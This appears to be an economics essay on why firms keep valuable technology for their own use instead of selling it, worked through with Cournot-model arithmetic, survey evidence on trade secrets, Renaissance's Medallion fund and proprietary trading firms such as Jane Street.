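# Why some firms keep their best technology for their own use, and whether frontier AI developers will do the same

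## The choice between using a technology and selling it

A firm that owns a valuable technology has to decide who gets to use it. Most owners sell it in some form, by licensing patents, renting out machines or charging for software. A few keep their best technology to themselves, and some of these have done extremely well. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, runs its Medallion fund on trading methods it has never sold. Google ran its search engine for years on computing systems that no other company could buy. Developers of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date, now face the same choice. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models, but they are not obliged to keep selling the best ones.

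It seems odd at first that an owner would turn down every offer for a technology. If the technology is worth a lot to its owner, it is presumably worth a lot to somebody else too, so there should be a price at which both would gain.

A potato grower who found an unusually good way to forecast local frosts could plant weeks before her neighbours and, for part of the spring, be the only person in town with new potatoes to sell. Using the forecasts only to time her own planting would be *in-house use*, in which a firm uses a technology in its own operations and gives outsiders no access to it. Selling her neighbours the instruments and instructions would be *direct sale*, in which outsiders buy, rent or license the technology itself and decide how to use it. She could also sell a neighbour a share in the early crop, or charge for a nightly forecast without explaining how she makes it. Either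 would be *indirect sale*, in which outsiders buy a share in, or a product of, what the firm does with the technology, but never get the technology itself.

A firm keeps its method whether it uses it in-house or sells it indirectly, and the line between the two is not sharp. Almost any firm that uses a process in-house sells something that results from it. The grower's own potatoes, for example, are in a sense a product of the forecasts.

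### When a licence pays

*Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) splits the effect of a licence on the owner's profit into two parts. The *revenue effect* is what the owner gains in fees. *Rent dissipation* is what the owner loses in its own market because the buyer now competes with the same technology ("rent" is the economist's word for profit above what full competition would allow). The owner should license only if the revenue effect is larger. The potato grower would weigh a neighbour's fee against the fall in the price of new potatoes once two people have them.

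How far profits fall depends on how the firms compete, which economists usually analyze with a model that the French mathematician Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In this model, several firms sell the same good. Each decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles at the level where everything sells. A firm that produces more lowers the price for every firm but considers only the loss on its own sales. Each firm therefore produces more than would be best for the firms as a group, and the problem gets worse as the number of firms rises.

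Let the price be P = 1 − Q, where Q is the total quantity, and let production cost nothing. A firm that produces q while its rivals produce R earns q(1 − q − R), which is highest at q = (1 − R)/2. If all n firms are alike, then R = (n − 1)q, so q = 1/(n + 1). The price is also 1/(n + 1), so each firm earns 1/(n + 1)², and all of them together earn n/(n + 1)².

| Firms with the technology | Profit of each | Profit of all together |
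|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

Suppose a sole owner licenses its technology to one competitor for a fee equal to the competitor's entire profit. The owner then earns 0.111 from its own sales and 0.111 from the fee, a total of 0.222, compared with 0.25 before licensing. To break even, it would need a fee of 0.139, which is more than the buyer's profit of 0.111. The owner can therefore rationally refuse any price the buyer could pay. Licensing reduces the total profit the two firms can divide, so no deal leaves both better off.

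Arora and Fosfuri give the general test in a footnote. If π(N) is the profit of a typical firm when N firms compete, one more licence is worth 2π(N + 1) − π(N) to the firm that sells it, provided the seller captures everything the buyer earns. With one firm in the market and the numbers above, that is 2 × 0.111 − 0.25, a loss of about 0.028. Real sellers rarely capture everything. In an earlier version of the model, Arora and Fosfuri (1998), in *Licensing in the Presence of Competing Technologies*, let the owner receive only a fraction of the buyer's profit and charged it a fixed cost for every deal, and they proved that a sole owner never licenses. An owner who gets half of the buyer's profit, for instance, ends up with 0.167. (With several owners of rival technologies the sum can come out the other way.)

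The result rests on four assumptions, and real cases often break at least one.

Arora and Gambardella (2010), in *The Market for Technology*, point out that a licensee does much less damage to the owner if it sells in a "distant" market rather than the owner's own. A market can be distant because it is in another place or because the licensee makes a different product. If the potato grower licenses somebody in an equally large town that she never supplies, she keeps her 0.25 and can collect up to 0.25 more.

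In this case, the firms are equally capable. A buyer that can produce at lower cost than the owner, or make a better product, can raise the firms' combined profit enough to cover what the owner loses by selling the technology.

The fee is a fixed sum. A royalty on each unit would instead lead the licensee to produce less, which would keep the price higher. But with equal firms and no costs, the sellers' combined profit can never exceed 0.25, however the contract divides it, so even the best royalty could only return the owner's profit to its level before licensing.

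This also assumes that nobody enters without a licence, which eventually stops being true for most technologies. The owner therefore earns 0.25 only during its *lead time*, the period before others have something as good. Once a rival develops its own version, the owner's profit falls to 0.111, even if it never sold a licence.

Some evidence from one industry, chemicals, fits the rule. Arora and Gambardella cite a 1989 study in which Marvin Lieberman found that licensing was less common for chemical products with few producers. The little licensing there was came from foreign firms and firms that did not make the product, both of which had little or no profit in that market to lose. The rule does not make selling technology rare in general. American corporations took in $66 billion of royalties from unaffiliated parties in 1996, according to a figure that Arora and Fosfuri quote.

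### The trouble with selling a secret

The buyers discussed so far knew what they were buying, but the buyer of a secret does not. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes this as a paradox. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". The potato grower's neighbour will want to know how the forecasts work before he pays for them, but once she has explained, he can make his own.

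Even if the first buyer pays, he can then reproduce the information at little or no cost, so a single sale may end the owner's monopoly. Arrow concluded that, without special legal protection, the original owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it. Even then, some of the information gets out, because using it productively reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

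Arrow also noted that buyers who cannot inspect information before paying for it may judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. Although Arrow did not say so, buyers who pay the average price underpay most for the best secrets, so the owners of those secrets have the most reason to keep them.

An owner can get around the paradox with a patent, which lets it show the invention and still charge for it. Without a patent, the owner can threaten to disclose the secret to others, creating more competition for a licensee who breaks the deal, as in a 1994 model by James Anton and Dennis Yao. In *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms’ Incentives for Technology Licensing*, Arora and Ceccagnoli (2006) found such schemes plausible but wrote that nobody knew how much they mattered in practice. A more ordinary solution is indirect sale, since a customer can taste the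 potatoes, or check a fund's past returns, without learning anything about the method behind them.

### What the owner needs besides the technology

Arrow qualified his point about own use by adding that it may not do the owner much good, since others might exploit the information better. David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* builds a theory on roughly this point. Knowledge earns nothing until somebody combines it with *complementary assets*, the other things needed to make money from a technology, such as customers, capital, data, factories or licences to operate.

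His opening example is the CAT scanner, which takes cross-sectional X-ray pictures of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, did the research behind it, and EMI introduced the machine in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead to later entrants, and within eight it had left the business, so other firms made the lasting money.

In Teece's account, an owner's best choice depends on how easily others can copy the technology and how specialised the other assets it needs are. Universal Oil Products, a research firm that developed refining processes for the petroleum industry, could rely on licensing because its technology was hard to copy and its customers could supply the other assets. Licensing is riskier when someone has to build a plant or a service network to fit the technology, because that investment is worthless if the two sides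 fall out. The owner may then do better to build or buy the assets itself. If the technology is easy to copy, owning the specialised assets can matter more than having invented it.

This connects with rent dissipation, because a laboratory that makes no product has no product profits to lose, so any fee is a gain. A large producer could lose a lot of profit by licensing, and it has less need of other firms' help. In Arora and Fosfuri's model, too, research laboratories license more, other things equal. In-house use therefore suits an owner that already has the capital and customers, or can get them before its lead time runs out.

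Breadth of use, by contrast, favors selling. A technology like electricity has uses in far more industries than any one firm could enter, so most of its potential buyers are in distant markets, where a sale does little harm to the owner's business. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) thought that AI might eventually join this class, and warned that the pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value they create. He also expected machine learning to be most profitable in firm-specific uses, reasoning that an algorithm learns faster when its task is narrow. That expectation has held up poorly, since the frontier models that developers sell today are general and have customers in many lines of work.

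### How firms rate secrecy against patents

If secrets are as hard to sell as Arrow thought, we would expect firms to protect their inventions with secrecy, especially technology that customers never handle. Two large surveys of American manufacturers support this, with one complication.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting an innovation from one (not at all effective) to seven (very effective). Secrecy scored 4.31 and patents 3.52 for new production processes, but secrecy scored 3.57 and patents 4.33 for new products. Levin and colleagues' explanation is that a firm wants to sell its product as widely as possible, and any buyer can take it apart, whereas the firm can keep a process inside its factory. Lead time scored higher than both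 secrecy and patents, at 5.11 for processes and 5.41 for products. Executives also rated patents lower as a source of royalties than as a way to stop copying, which Levin and colleagues took as a sign that licensing deals are hard to make.

In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 industrial research laboratories for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), asking for what share of recent innovations each method of protection had worked. Secrecy had worked for 51.0 percent of product innovations and 50.6 percent of process innovations, against 34.8 and 23.3 percent for patents, so it was now ahead of patents for products as well. Among the 33 industries that both this survey and the earlier one covered, the number in which secrecy ranked first or second for products rose from zero to 24. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, but they doubted that it came from the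 different wording of the questions, partly because a separate 1995 pilot survey by the National Science Foundation, which used a scale like the earlier survey's, also put secrecy well ahead of patents.

Later data covering the whole economy show the same pattern. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) used government surveys from 2008 to 2015 and found that firms rated utility patents, the ordinary kind for inventions, below trade secrets. In 2018, 8.6 percent of American companies called trade secrets very important and 3.3 percent called utility patents very important, according to *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*, a table from NCSES, the federal government's science statistics centre. Most companies had little use for either. Patents still matter, though, because the 1.4 percent of firms that obtain them do 87 percent of the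 research and development, Mezzanotti and Simcoe report.

The surveys measure only secrecy, which is different from in-house use. Coca-Cola, for example, keeps its syrup formula secret but sells the drink to the public. The evidence on firms that refuse outright to let others have a technology comes from a small number of cases. These include proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own capital rather than clients' money and depend on *trading edges*, repeatable ways to predict prices better than other traders do.

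| Owner | What it kept | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Technologies | The Medallion fund's trading methods, and later the fund itself | Everyone outside the firm; outside investors in the case of the fund | The methods since 1988, the fund since 2005 |
| Proprietary trading firms | Trading edges | Rival traders | Until rivals find or match them |
| Google | Internal computing systems, including its own AI chips | Other technology companies | About three years for the chips, about ten for the Bigtable database |
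| Amazon | Warehouse robots from Kiva Systems, a maker it bought in 2012 | Other retailers | More than a decade |
| DuPont | A process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment | Rival pigment makers | Decades |

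## Medallion: a strategy that can absorb only so much money

Renaissance Technologies has never sold its trading methods, but until 2005 outsiders could own shares in Medallion, the fund that used them. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker, founded the firm in 1982, and it opened Medallion in 1988 with $20 million. Medallion is a hedge fund, a private investment fund open only to wealthy people and institutions, and has probably been the most profitable one for its size.

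### Small edges, many trades and borrowed money

Renaissance keeps the details of its methods secret, but former employees, investors and government filings have revealed their outline. Its computers search prices and other data for patterns that predict small price moves, and most of the patterns are weak. In 2013 Peter Brown, by then joint chief executive, gave the example of Paris, where share prices were less likely to rise on cloudy days. That pattern held only slightly more than half the time and made little money, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*. Brown argued that other traders would long ago have traded away the profit from any strong, sensible signal, so Renaissance looks for many weak ones.

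Robert Mercer, who ran the firm jointly with Brown for some years, allegedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75 percent of its trades (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). If each trade independently wins or loses one dollar, the average gain at that rate is 1.5 cents a trade. Over 100 trades, the expected gain is $1.50 and the typical swing around it is $10, so luck decides the result. Over a million trades, the expected gain is $15,000 and the typical swing is only $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible. Renaissance made 26 to 39 million trades a year, according to a Senate inquiry into the fund's taxes covered in Institutional Investor's *The Morning Brief*. Real trades are less independent than in this example, so the real risk is higher.

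The third ingredient is leverage, or trading with borrowed money as well as the investors' own. "On an unlevered basis, our models produce modest returns with very low volatility," Brown told the Senate. Low volatility makes heavy borrowing tolerable. Suppose a fund borrows $4 for each $1 its investors put in and earns 15 percent on the whole $5. It makes 75 cents and pays perhaps 12 cents of interest, so the return on the investors' money is 63 percent instead of 15 percent. Medallion's share positions generally equalled four to five times its investors' capital, according to the Department of Labor's *Proposed Exemptions From Certain Prohibited Transaction Restrictions* (2012), which relied on Renaissance's own figures. The Senate inquiry found that the firm had been able to borrow as much as $17 per dollar.

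All of this runs as one system. Bloomberg reported that by 2016 Medallion combined dozens of strategies in several million lines of code, and that anyone on the research staff could work on any part of it. Many investment firms have separate teams that guard their ideas from each other. A single system avoids this secrecy and presumably also lets Renaissance count the cost of all its trades together, which matters a good deal for how large the fund can get.

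### How the fund closed

Medallion started poorly. It gained 8.8 percent in 1988 and lost 4.1 percent in 1989, and at its worst it was about 30 percent below its peak. Renaissance rebuilt the system around shorter-term trades, and the fund returned 56 percent after fees in 1990.

In 1993 Renaissance stopped taking new money from outsiders, though it let existing outside investors stay for another twelve years. It also raised its share of profits from 20 percent to as much as 44 percent, while still charging 5 percent of assets. Hedge funds typically charged 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits.

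Accounts of when Medallion closed to outside investors differ by a year. Teitelbaum (2007), in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, dates the return of nearly all outside capital to 2005. Institutional Investor, a trade magazine, reported that Renaissance had asked its staff to buy out the outside investors, and that from 2006 only employees, former employees and their families could invest. The accounts are consistent if the buyout took place in late 2005 and the new rule began in January 2006.

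By April 2011 the firm, its owners and its employees held all but 0.13 percent of Medallion, according to the Department of Labor. The remaining $13.4 million belonged to outsiders who worked for businesses in which Renaissance had a stake.

Insiders cannot leave their profits in the fund either. Renaissance pays profits out to stop the fund from growing, every six months according to Bloomberg. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, list the fund's size and trading profit for each year from 1988 to 2018, using figures from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The fund held about $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. In the latter period it made about $64 billion before fees without growing. Renaissance reported a similar fund size to the government, $10.3 billion in March 2013, for a notice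 in the Federal Register (2014). After Simons's death, Oster and Burton (2024) wrote in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* that he believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large.

### 66, 63 or 39 percent

Published figures for Medallion's yearly return range from about 32 to nearly 80 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Three of the best-known figures come from a 2019 paper by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, which the investment research service CXO Advisory summarized.

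| Yearly return | What it measures | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.1% | Simple average before fees | 1988–2018 | CXO Advisory |
| 63.3% | Compound growth before fees | 1988–2018 | CXO Advisory |
| 39.2% | Simple average after fees | 1988–2018 | CXO Advisory |
| 31.8% | Growth before fees if payouts earn nothing | 1988–2018 | Guo and Liu |
| 76.9% | Average before fees | 20 years to about 2011 | Department of Labor |
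| 71.9% | Average before fees | 1994–2013 | Federal Register |
| Almost 40% | Average after fees | 1988–2023 | Oster and Burton |

A simple average adds up the yearly returns and divides by the number of years. A compound return is the steady yearly rate that would have produced the same final sum. A fund that doubles one year and earns nothing the next has an average return of 50 percent but a compound return of 41 percent. Medallion's 66.1 percent average return and 63.3 percent compound return can therefore both be right.

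Fees explain the drop to 39 percent. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) works through the arithmetic for a year with a 71.8 percent return. The firm takes a 5 percent fee, which leaves 66.8 percent, and then takes 44 percent of that, which leaves the investor 37.4 percent. The same calculation on a 66.1 percent return gives about 34 percent. The reported average of 39 percent is higher, probably because fees were lower in the early years and not every investor paid the top rate.

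Guo and Liu object to the compound figure. At 63.2 percent a year, their own version of it, the original $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018, whereas Medallion's trading profits over those 31 years came to just over $100 billion. No investor could have earned the compound rate for long, because Renaissance kept returning money to investors. This is a good objection to stories about $100 turning into $400 million. But their substitute of 31.8 percent understates what investors could have earned, since it assumes they earned nothing on the money paid out to them, and it is a poor measure of how good the trading was. Profit in dollars avoids both problems, and it averaged about $7 billion a year from 2010 to 2018.

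In 2026, Duprey's *The Greatest Fund Ever?* put Medallion's long-run return at 39.9 percent a year after fees, close to earlier figures. But it also wrongly described the 66.1 percent average as a compound rate and said the fund had never had a losing year, although Medallion lost money in 1989.

### Why more money can mean less profit

Even a fund that makes 66 percent a year can use only so much money, because its own orders move prices. This effect is called market impact. Buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, so a large trader gets worse prices than a small one.

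Suppose a share is about to rise to $10.06, and sellers are offering a lot of 1,000 shares at $10.00, another at $10.01, and so on, a cent higher each time. A fund that knows about the rise makes $60 on the first lot, $50 on the second, and nothing on the seventh, so it should stop there, with a profit of $210. If it bought 13,000 shares, the losses on the last six lots would cancel the gains on the first six. The average profit per lot falls by $5 with each lot it adds.

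The same thing happens to a whole fund. Let K be the fund's capital and suppose that its return falls in a straight line as K grows, so the return is a − bK. Here a is the return on the very first dollar, and b is how fast the return falls. Total profit is then

K(a − bK) = aK − bK².

An extra dollar adds a − 2bK to this profit. That amount reaches zero at K = a/2b, the strategy's *capacity limit*. Adding money beyond this limit reduces total profit because the strategy's own trades move prices against it. At the limit, the average return per dollar is a/2, half the return on the first dollar.

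An invented case with a = 1.32 and b = 0.066, with K in billions of dollars, gives numbers of about Medallion's size.

| Capital | Return | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 119% | $2.4 billion |
| $5 billion | 99% | $4.95 billion |
| $10 billion | 66% | $6.6 billion |
| $15 billion | 33% | $4.95 billion |
| $20 billion | 0% | $0 |

The fund makes the same profit on $5 billion as on $15 billion. A 33 percent return at $15 billion would still please almost any investor, so a fund can grow past its limit without anybody complaining. A manager who charges a flat 2 percent of assets would earn more at $15 billion than at $10 billion, while the owner of the capital would make $1.65 billion a year less.

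The size of a fund's positions and how often they change determine how much it moves prices, so borrowed money counts too. At four to five times leverage, $10 billion of capital means $40 to $50 billion of shares. Borrowing and outside investment therefore use up the same limited capacity, and borrowing costs much less. A lender charges a few percent a year, while an outside investor in the invented case keeps about 34 percent even after Medallion's fees. The firm still needs some capital of its own to absorb losses, but far less than the size of its positions would suggest.

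Medallion's return fell as the fund grew, but less steeply than the straight line in the invented case. When the fund roughly doubled in size after 2009, its average return before fees fell from about 81 percent (2002 to 2009) to about 72 percent (2010 to 2018), by Guo and Liu's figures, and its average yearly profit rose from $4.2 billion to $7.1 billion. In the invented case, the same doubling would have cut the return by a third. Either the real fund was further from its limit at $5 billion than the example assumes, or the limit rose as Renaissance found more to trade.

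The limit on Medallion's size can rise. When Renaissance stopped taking new money in 1993, the fund held just $122 million and traded almost nothing but futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price set now. Brown and Mercer joined that year and took about four years to get share trading working, and shares later brought in most of the profit. The fund more than doubled in size by 1994 and then returned 93 percent before fees, so it was probably not close to any limit in 1993. Simons seems to have closed it early, perhaps because he could not know where the limit was. Nobody outside the firm knows where it is now, but a fund that has stayed near $10 billion for years while returning about $7 billion a year is presumably close to it.

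### Why insiders bought the outsiders out

A capacity limit gives a firm a reason to turn money away, but it does not determine whose money the firm should accept. If a strategy can use only $10 billion at a time, the firm can invest outsiders' money and collect fees, or invest its own.

Suppose outsiders own half of the fund in the invented case, or $5 billion, and their half earns $3.3 billion, a 66 percent return before fees. The firm charges them 5 percent of their capital, or $0.25 billion, and then 44 percent of the remaining $3.05 billion in profit, or $1.34 billion. It collects about $1.6 billion, and the outsiders keep about $1.7 billion. If insiders owned that half instead, they would get all $3.3 billion.

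Insiders have to put up $5 billion to do this, so it is worthwhile only if the extra $1.7 billion exceeds what the $5 billion would earn elsewhere. The extra is a return of 34 percent a year, and almost nothing else available to them pays that much. Buying out the outsiders is therefore an excellent investment for insiders who can afford it. It also means that once the firm had enough money of its own, even Medallion's notoriously high fees were too low to make outside money worth having.

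Renaissance's people had billions of dollars by 2005, which they did not have in 1993. The money came mostly from Medallion, which made about $15 billion before fees between 2000 and 2005, nearly three times its size at the time. Renaissance's finance chief, Mark Silber, gave a simpler reason for buying out the outside investors, which was that the firm wanted to limit the fund's size to keep returns high. That explains why the firm capped the fund, but not why it kept insiders as the owners rather than outsiders. Medallion stayed at about the same size for four years after the outsiders left, and then nearly doubled.

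Insiders still pay the fees. Rekenthaler was puzzled that employees would in effect tax themselves, but the fees moved money from everyone who invested in the fund to the people who owned the firm. In 2011, about 100 of Renaissance's 275 employees owned part of it. The profit fee ranged from 20 to 44 percent, depending on the investor, and averaged about 36 percent. Including the return on its own investment, Renaissance received about 54 percent of Medallion's trading profits. At the 36 percent rate, the firm would collect only $1.35 billion from the hypothetical outsiders, which makes the buyout look even better.

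### What the outsiders had been buying

Medallion's outside investors never had the algorithms. They owned shares in a portfolio that Renaissance managed, and they saw the returns but not the forecasts. Renaissance sold them the use of its algorithms only indirectly, and it stopped doing so when it closed the fund to them.

Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, analyze this choice for a single seller, who can either sell traders some version of its forecast (direct sale) or sell them shares in a portfolio built from it (indirect sale). With identical traders and a fixed price per unit, direct sale can capture more of what the information is worth to buyers, while indirect sale gives the seller more control over how they use it. Which is more profitable depends on how much of the forecast the market price reveals. Trading on a forecast pushes the price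 toward it, so anyone who watches prices can learn part of the forecast without paying the seller.

The capacity formula shows why control over the strategy is so valuable. Suppose Renaissance had sold its code to one other firm, and each then chose how much to invest to maximize its own profit, as in Cournot's model. In the invented case, the two firms would invest a combined $13.3 billion and earn $5.9 billion, compared with $6.6 billion for a single owner. Ten firms would invest $18.2 billion in total and earn only $2.2 billion. A contract could in theory cap each buyer's trading, but the seller would have to monitor compliance, and a buyer could still pass the forecasts on.

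A shareholder in Medallion could do none of this. Renaissance alone decided how much to trade, so having more outside shareholders would not have moved prices any further. Selling shares therefore avoided rent dissipation, but it gave outsiders part of the profit. That was worth it while the firm was short of capital, one of the complementary assets that Teece describes, but not once it had plenty.

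### The funds outsiders can still buy

In August 2005, just before it closed Medallion completely, Renaissance opened a new fund, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, to pension plans and wealthy investors. Simons said it could in theory manage $100 billion. Medallion turned over its holdings dozens of times a year, while the new fund kept shares for months or longer, Teitelbaum reported. Slower trading requires fewer trades per dollar invested and moves prices less, but the forecasts behind it are also less profitable. The new fund aimed to beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies by 4 to 6 percentage points a year before fees, with leverage of about 2.5 to 1, according to another issue of Institutional Investor's *The Morning Brief*.

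In the formula, both a and b were much lower for the new fund, especially b. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.0005, for instance, profit peaks at $5 billion, when the fund holds $100 billion and returns 5 percent. Renaissance's staff could not have supplied $100 billion, so it made sense to sell shares in the new fund and charge fees, while keeping Medallion, which the firm's own money could fill.

Renaissance offered outsiders very different funds. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent, according to one of its investors. The equities fund lost 22.62 percent by late December, and the newer Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund lost 33.58 percent, Institutional Investor reported. The investor said that Medallion and the equities fund shared software and senior managers, but that there was no reason for their returns to move together. Medallion held positions for a much shorter time, so it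 could adjust when the pandemic upset historical patterns, and it used more leverage, which helped when markets recovered. By late December the equities fund had returned 8.05 percent a year since its launch, compared with 9.6 percent for the S&P 500.

Medallion's lead over the two open funds is real but easy to overstate. For 2018, Whyte compared Medallion's 76 percent return with 8.5 and 3.2 percent for the open funds, but the 76 percent was before fees. At the highest fee rates, an investor would have kept a return of about 40 percent.

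The open funds have recently done better. The equities fund gained 12.65 percent in November 2025 after a bad October, but was up only 2.34 percent for the year so far, according to Taub (2025), *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. By the end of October 2026, it was up 12.3 percent for the year and Diversified Alpha was up 22.4 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

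### Staff, withdrawals and privacy

Renaissance may have had other reasons to keep Medallion to itself. The best supported is that the fund helps the firm keep staff. Employees may buy a set allocation of shares, and the firm defers a quarter of their pay and invests it in Medallion for four years. In 2012 only seven people, three founders and four other owners, had the right to stay invested after leaving. InvestmentNews' *DOL green lights exclusive hedge fund's retirement plan* describes how Renaissance also won permission to put Medallion shares in employees' retirement accounts without charging its fees. In some of those accounts, future gains are also tax-free. Almost anyone who quits gives up one of the best investments in the world. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that this had helped protect the algorithms, since ideas spread when people change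 firms.

But this explanation depends on the capacity limit, because an outsider's dollar displaces an employee's only if the fund can't take both. If Medallion could take any amount of money, Renaissance could reward its staff with shares and sell shares to outsiders too.

Renaissance may also have closed Medallion to outsiders to avoid withdrawals, but this was probably a minor reason at most. Investors tend to leave after losses, and a fund that has to repay them must sell when prices are worst. In August 2007 Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, in a few days. Renaissance's executives were close to selling positions when the market recovered, and the fund finished the year up 85.9 percent. Frightened outside investors could have forced them to sell. Renaissance's equities fund, which was open to outsiders, held $25.6 billion in September 2007, but by April 2011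 all of the firm's client funds together held $5.8 billion. The equities fund's worst loss over that period was about 36 percent, so investors must have withdrawn billions. But when Medallion's outsiders left, the fund had not had a losing quarter since early 1999. Insiders can also withdraw every quarter, and Medallion's lenders could have forced sales no matter who owned the shares.

Outside investors also receive reports, which can leak. Teitelbaum's account of Medallion drew on its annual reports, one of which showed that the firm's computing power had grown fiftyfold between 1994 and 2000. Renaissance had also once shared Brown's example of cloudy Paris with outside investors. Neither disclosure would help a rival much, and Renaissance could have told its investors less, since they already accepted getting their monthly returns from a recorded phone message. When it wanted the retirement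 accounts for its staff, Renaissance disclosed its leverage, its fees and a breakdown of who owned the fund to the Labor Department, and the government then published all of this.

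## Trading firms: an edge that shrinks when a rival has it

Outside investors supplied part of Medallion's money for its first 17 years. Proprietary trading firms use only their own capital, so they have no outside investors to buy out. The largest is Jane Street, which started in New York in 1999 with a handful of people and now has about 3,500. Sen, a Reuters reporter, writes that it borrows money but has never taken outside capital.

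Much of these firms' business is market making, which means offering to buy and to sell the same thing all day. A market maker might bid $9.98 for a share and offer to sell it at $10.02. If one person sells to it and another buys from it, it earns four cents. It loses money to customers who know something it doesn't. If it sells at $10.02 and the share is worth $10.10 a minute later, it has lost eight cents, which is what it would earn from two such pairs of trades. Its profit therefore depends on how well it estimates what things are about to be worth. If its estimates are good enough, it can also bet on them directly and hold the position for minutes, days or longer.

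When a rival has the same estimates, a trading firm loses more than half its profit, because the two firms bid against each other. Suppose an option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a set price, is worth $10 according to the right model, and traders without the model bid $9. If only one firm has the model, it can bid $9.01 and make 99 cents on every contract. If a rival gets the model, it will bid $9.02, the first firm will answer with $9.03, and the bidding can go on until the sellers receive nearly the full $10 and the two firms have almost no profit left to share.

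Competition is milder when each firm wants only a limited position, as in Cournot's model. In that model, one equal rival cuts the first firm's profit by 56 percent, from 0.25 to 0.111. Splitting the old profit evenly would cut it by 50 percent. The other six percentage points are lost because the two firms together trade more than one firm would.

A rival also shrinks the edge by making both firms trade faster. A firm that alone knows a share is cheap can buy a little at a time, so that the price hardly moves and nobody notices. If a rival knows too, it may buy today what the firm leaves for tomorrow. Both firms therefore hurry, and their orders push the price up before either has bought much.

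### How much these firms make

Sen reported 2025 trading revenue for the three largest firms and for the bank JPMorgan. Trading revenue is roughly what a firm makes on its trades before it pays for staff and computers. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports the industry totals below, which come from the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich.

| | Trading revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
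| Jane Street | $39.6 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion |
| JPMorgan | $35.8 billion |
| Non-bank trading firms together | $114 billion |
| Banks together | $260.7 billion |

Non-bank firms made $84.3 billion by trading and investing their own capital, almost 60 percent more than the year before, and $30.2 billion from market making. Banks are still much bigger as a group, but Jane Street alone beat JPMorgan with about $11 million of revenue per employee.

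Jane Street's $39.6 billion includes gains on long-term investments, which don't come from a trading edge. The most important of these investments is a stake in the AI developer Anthropic. Unlike an edge, such a stake gains value when more people want the same thing. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that investments in private companies and funds added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, around 12 percent of that quarter's total. The share for the full year may have been quite different. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that revenue more than doubled to $15.5 billion in the fourth quarter, and an unknown part of that increase came from rising valuations of private companies.

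The two sources of profit had opposite results in July 2026, when Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, traced part of the loss to the firm's investment in Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, and to bad bets on Asian shares. Turner Batty, a partner, wrote to colleagues that the firm's short-term trading meanwhile "seems more profitable than ever". Even with the loss, Jane Street had taken in more than $40 billion for the year by mid-August, already an annual record. According to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*, Hudson River Trading made $11.4 billion in revenue in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

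These totals show that private edges can earn a great deal, but it takes a separate argument to show that the firms would have earned less by selling some of them.

### When it pays to sell an edge

The owner of a good forecast can trade on it, sell it to other traders, or do both. Admati and Pfleiderer (1988) analyzed this choice in *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets*. An owner who is indifferent to risk should trade alone, because every buyer becomes a competitor. An owner who dislikes risk may do better to sell, because the buyers take on some of the risk that the forecast is wrong.

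Adding traders' worry to Cournot's model shows how this works. Suppose the worry of holding a position of size q is equivalent to losing cq², where c is larger for more nervous traders. A lone owner's best position is then 1/(2 + 2c), which is worth 1/(4 + 4c) after subtracting the worry. If the owner sells the forecast to one equally nervous trader and both trade, their positions are worth 2(1 + c)/(3 + 2c)² in total. Assume the owner collects everything the buyer gains, so that it receives this whole total.

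| Nervousness (c) | Value if the owner trades alone | Value if it also sells to one buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.099 |

In the lower rows, competition still reduces profit, but the gain from sharing the risk is larger. The owner breaks even when c is about 0.2.

A shortage of capital has a similar effect. In the version without worry, the best position for a lone owner is 0.5. An owner who can afford only 0.1 makes 0.09. A rich buyer with the same forecast would add a position of 0.45, and together they would make about 0.25, so a wide range of prices would suit both.

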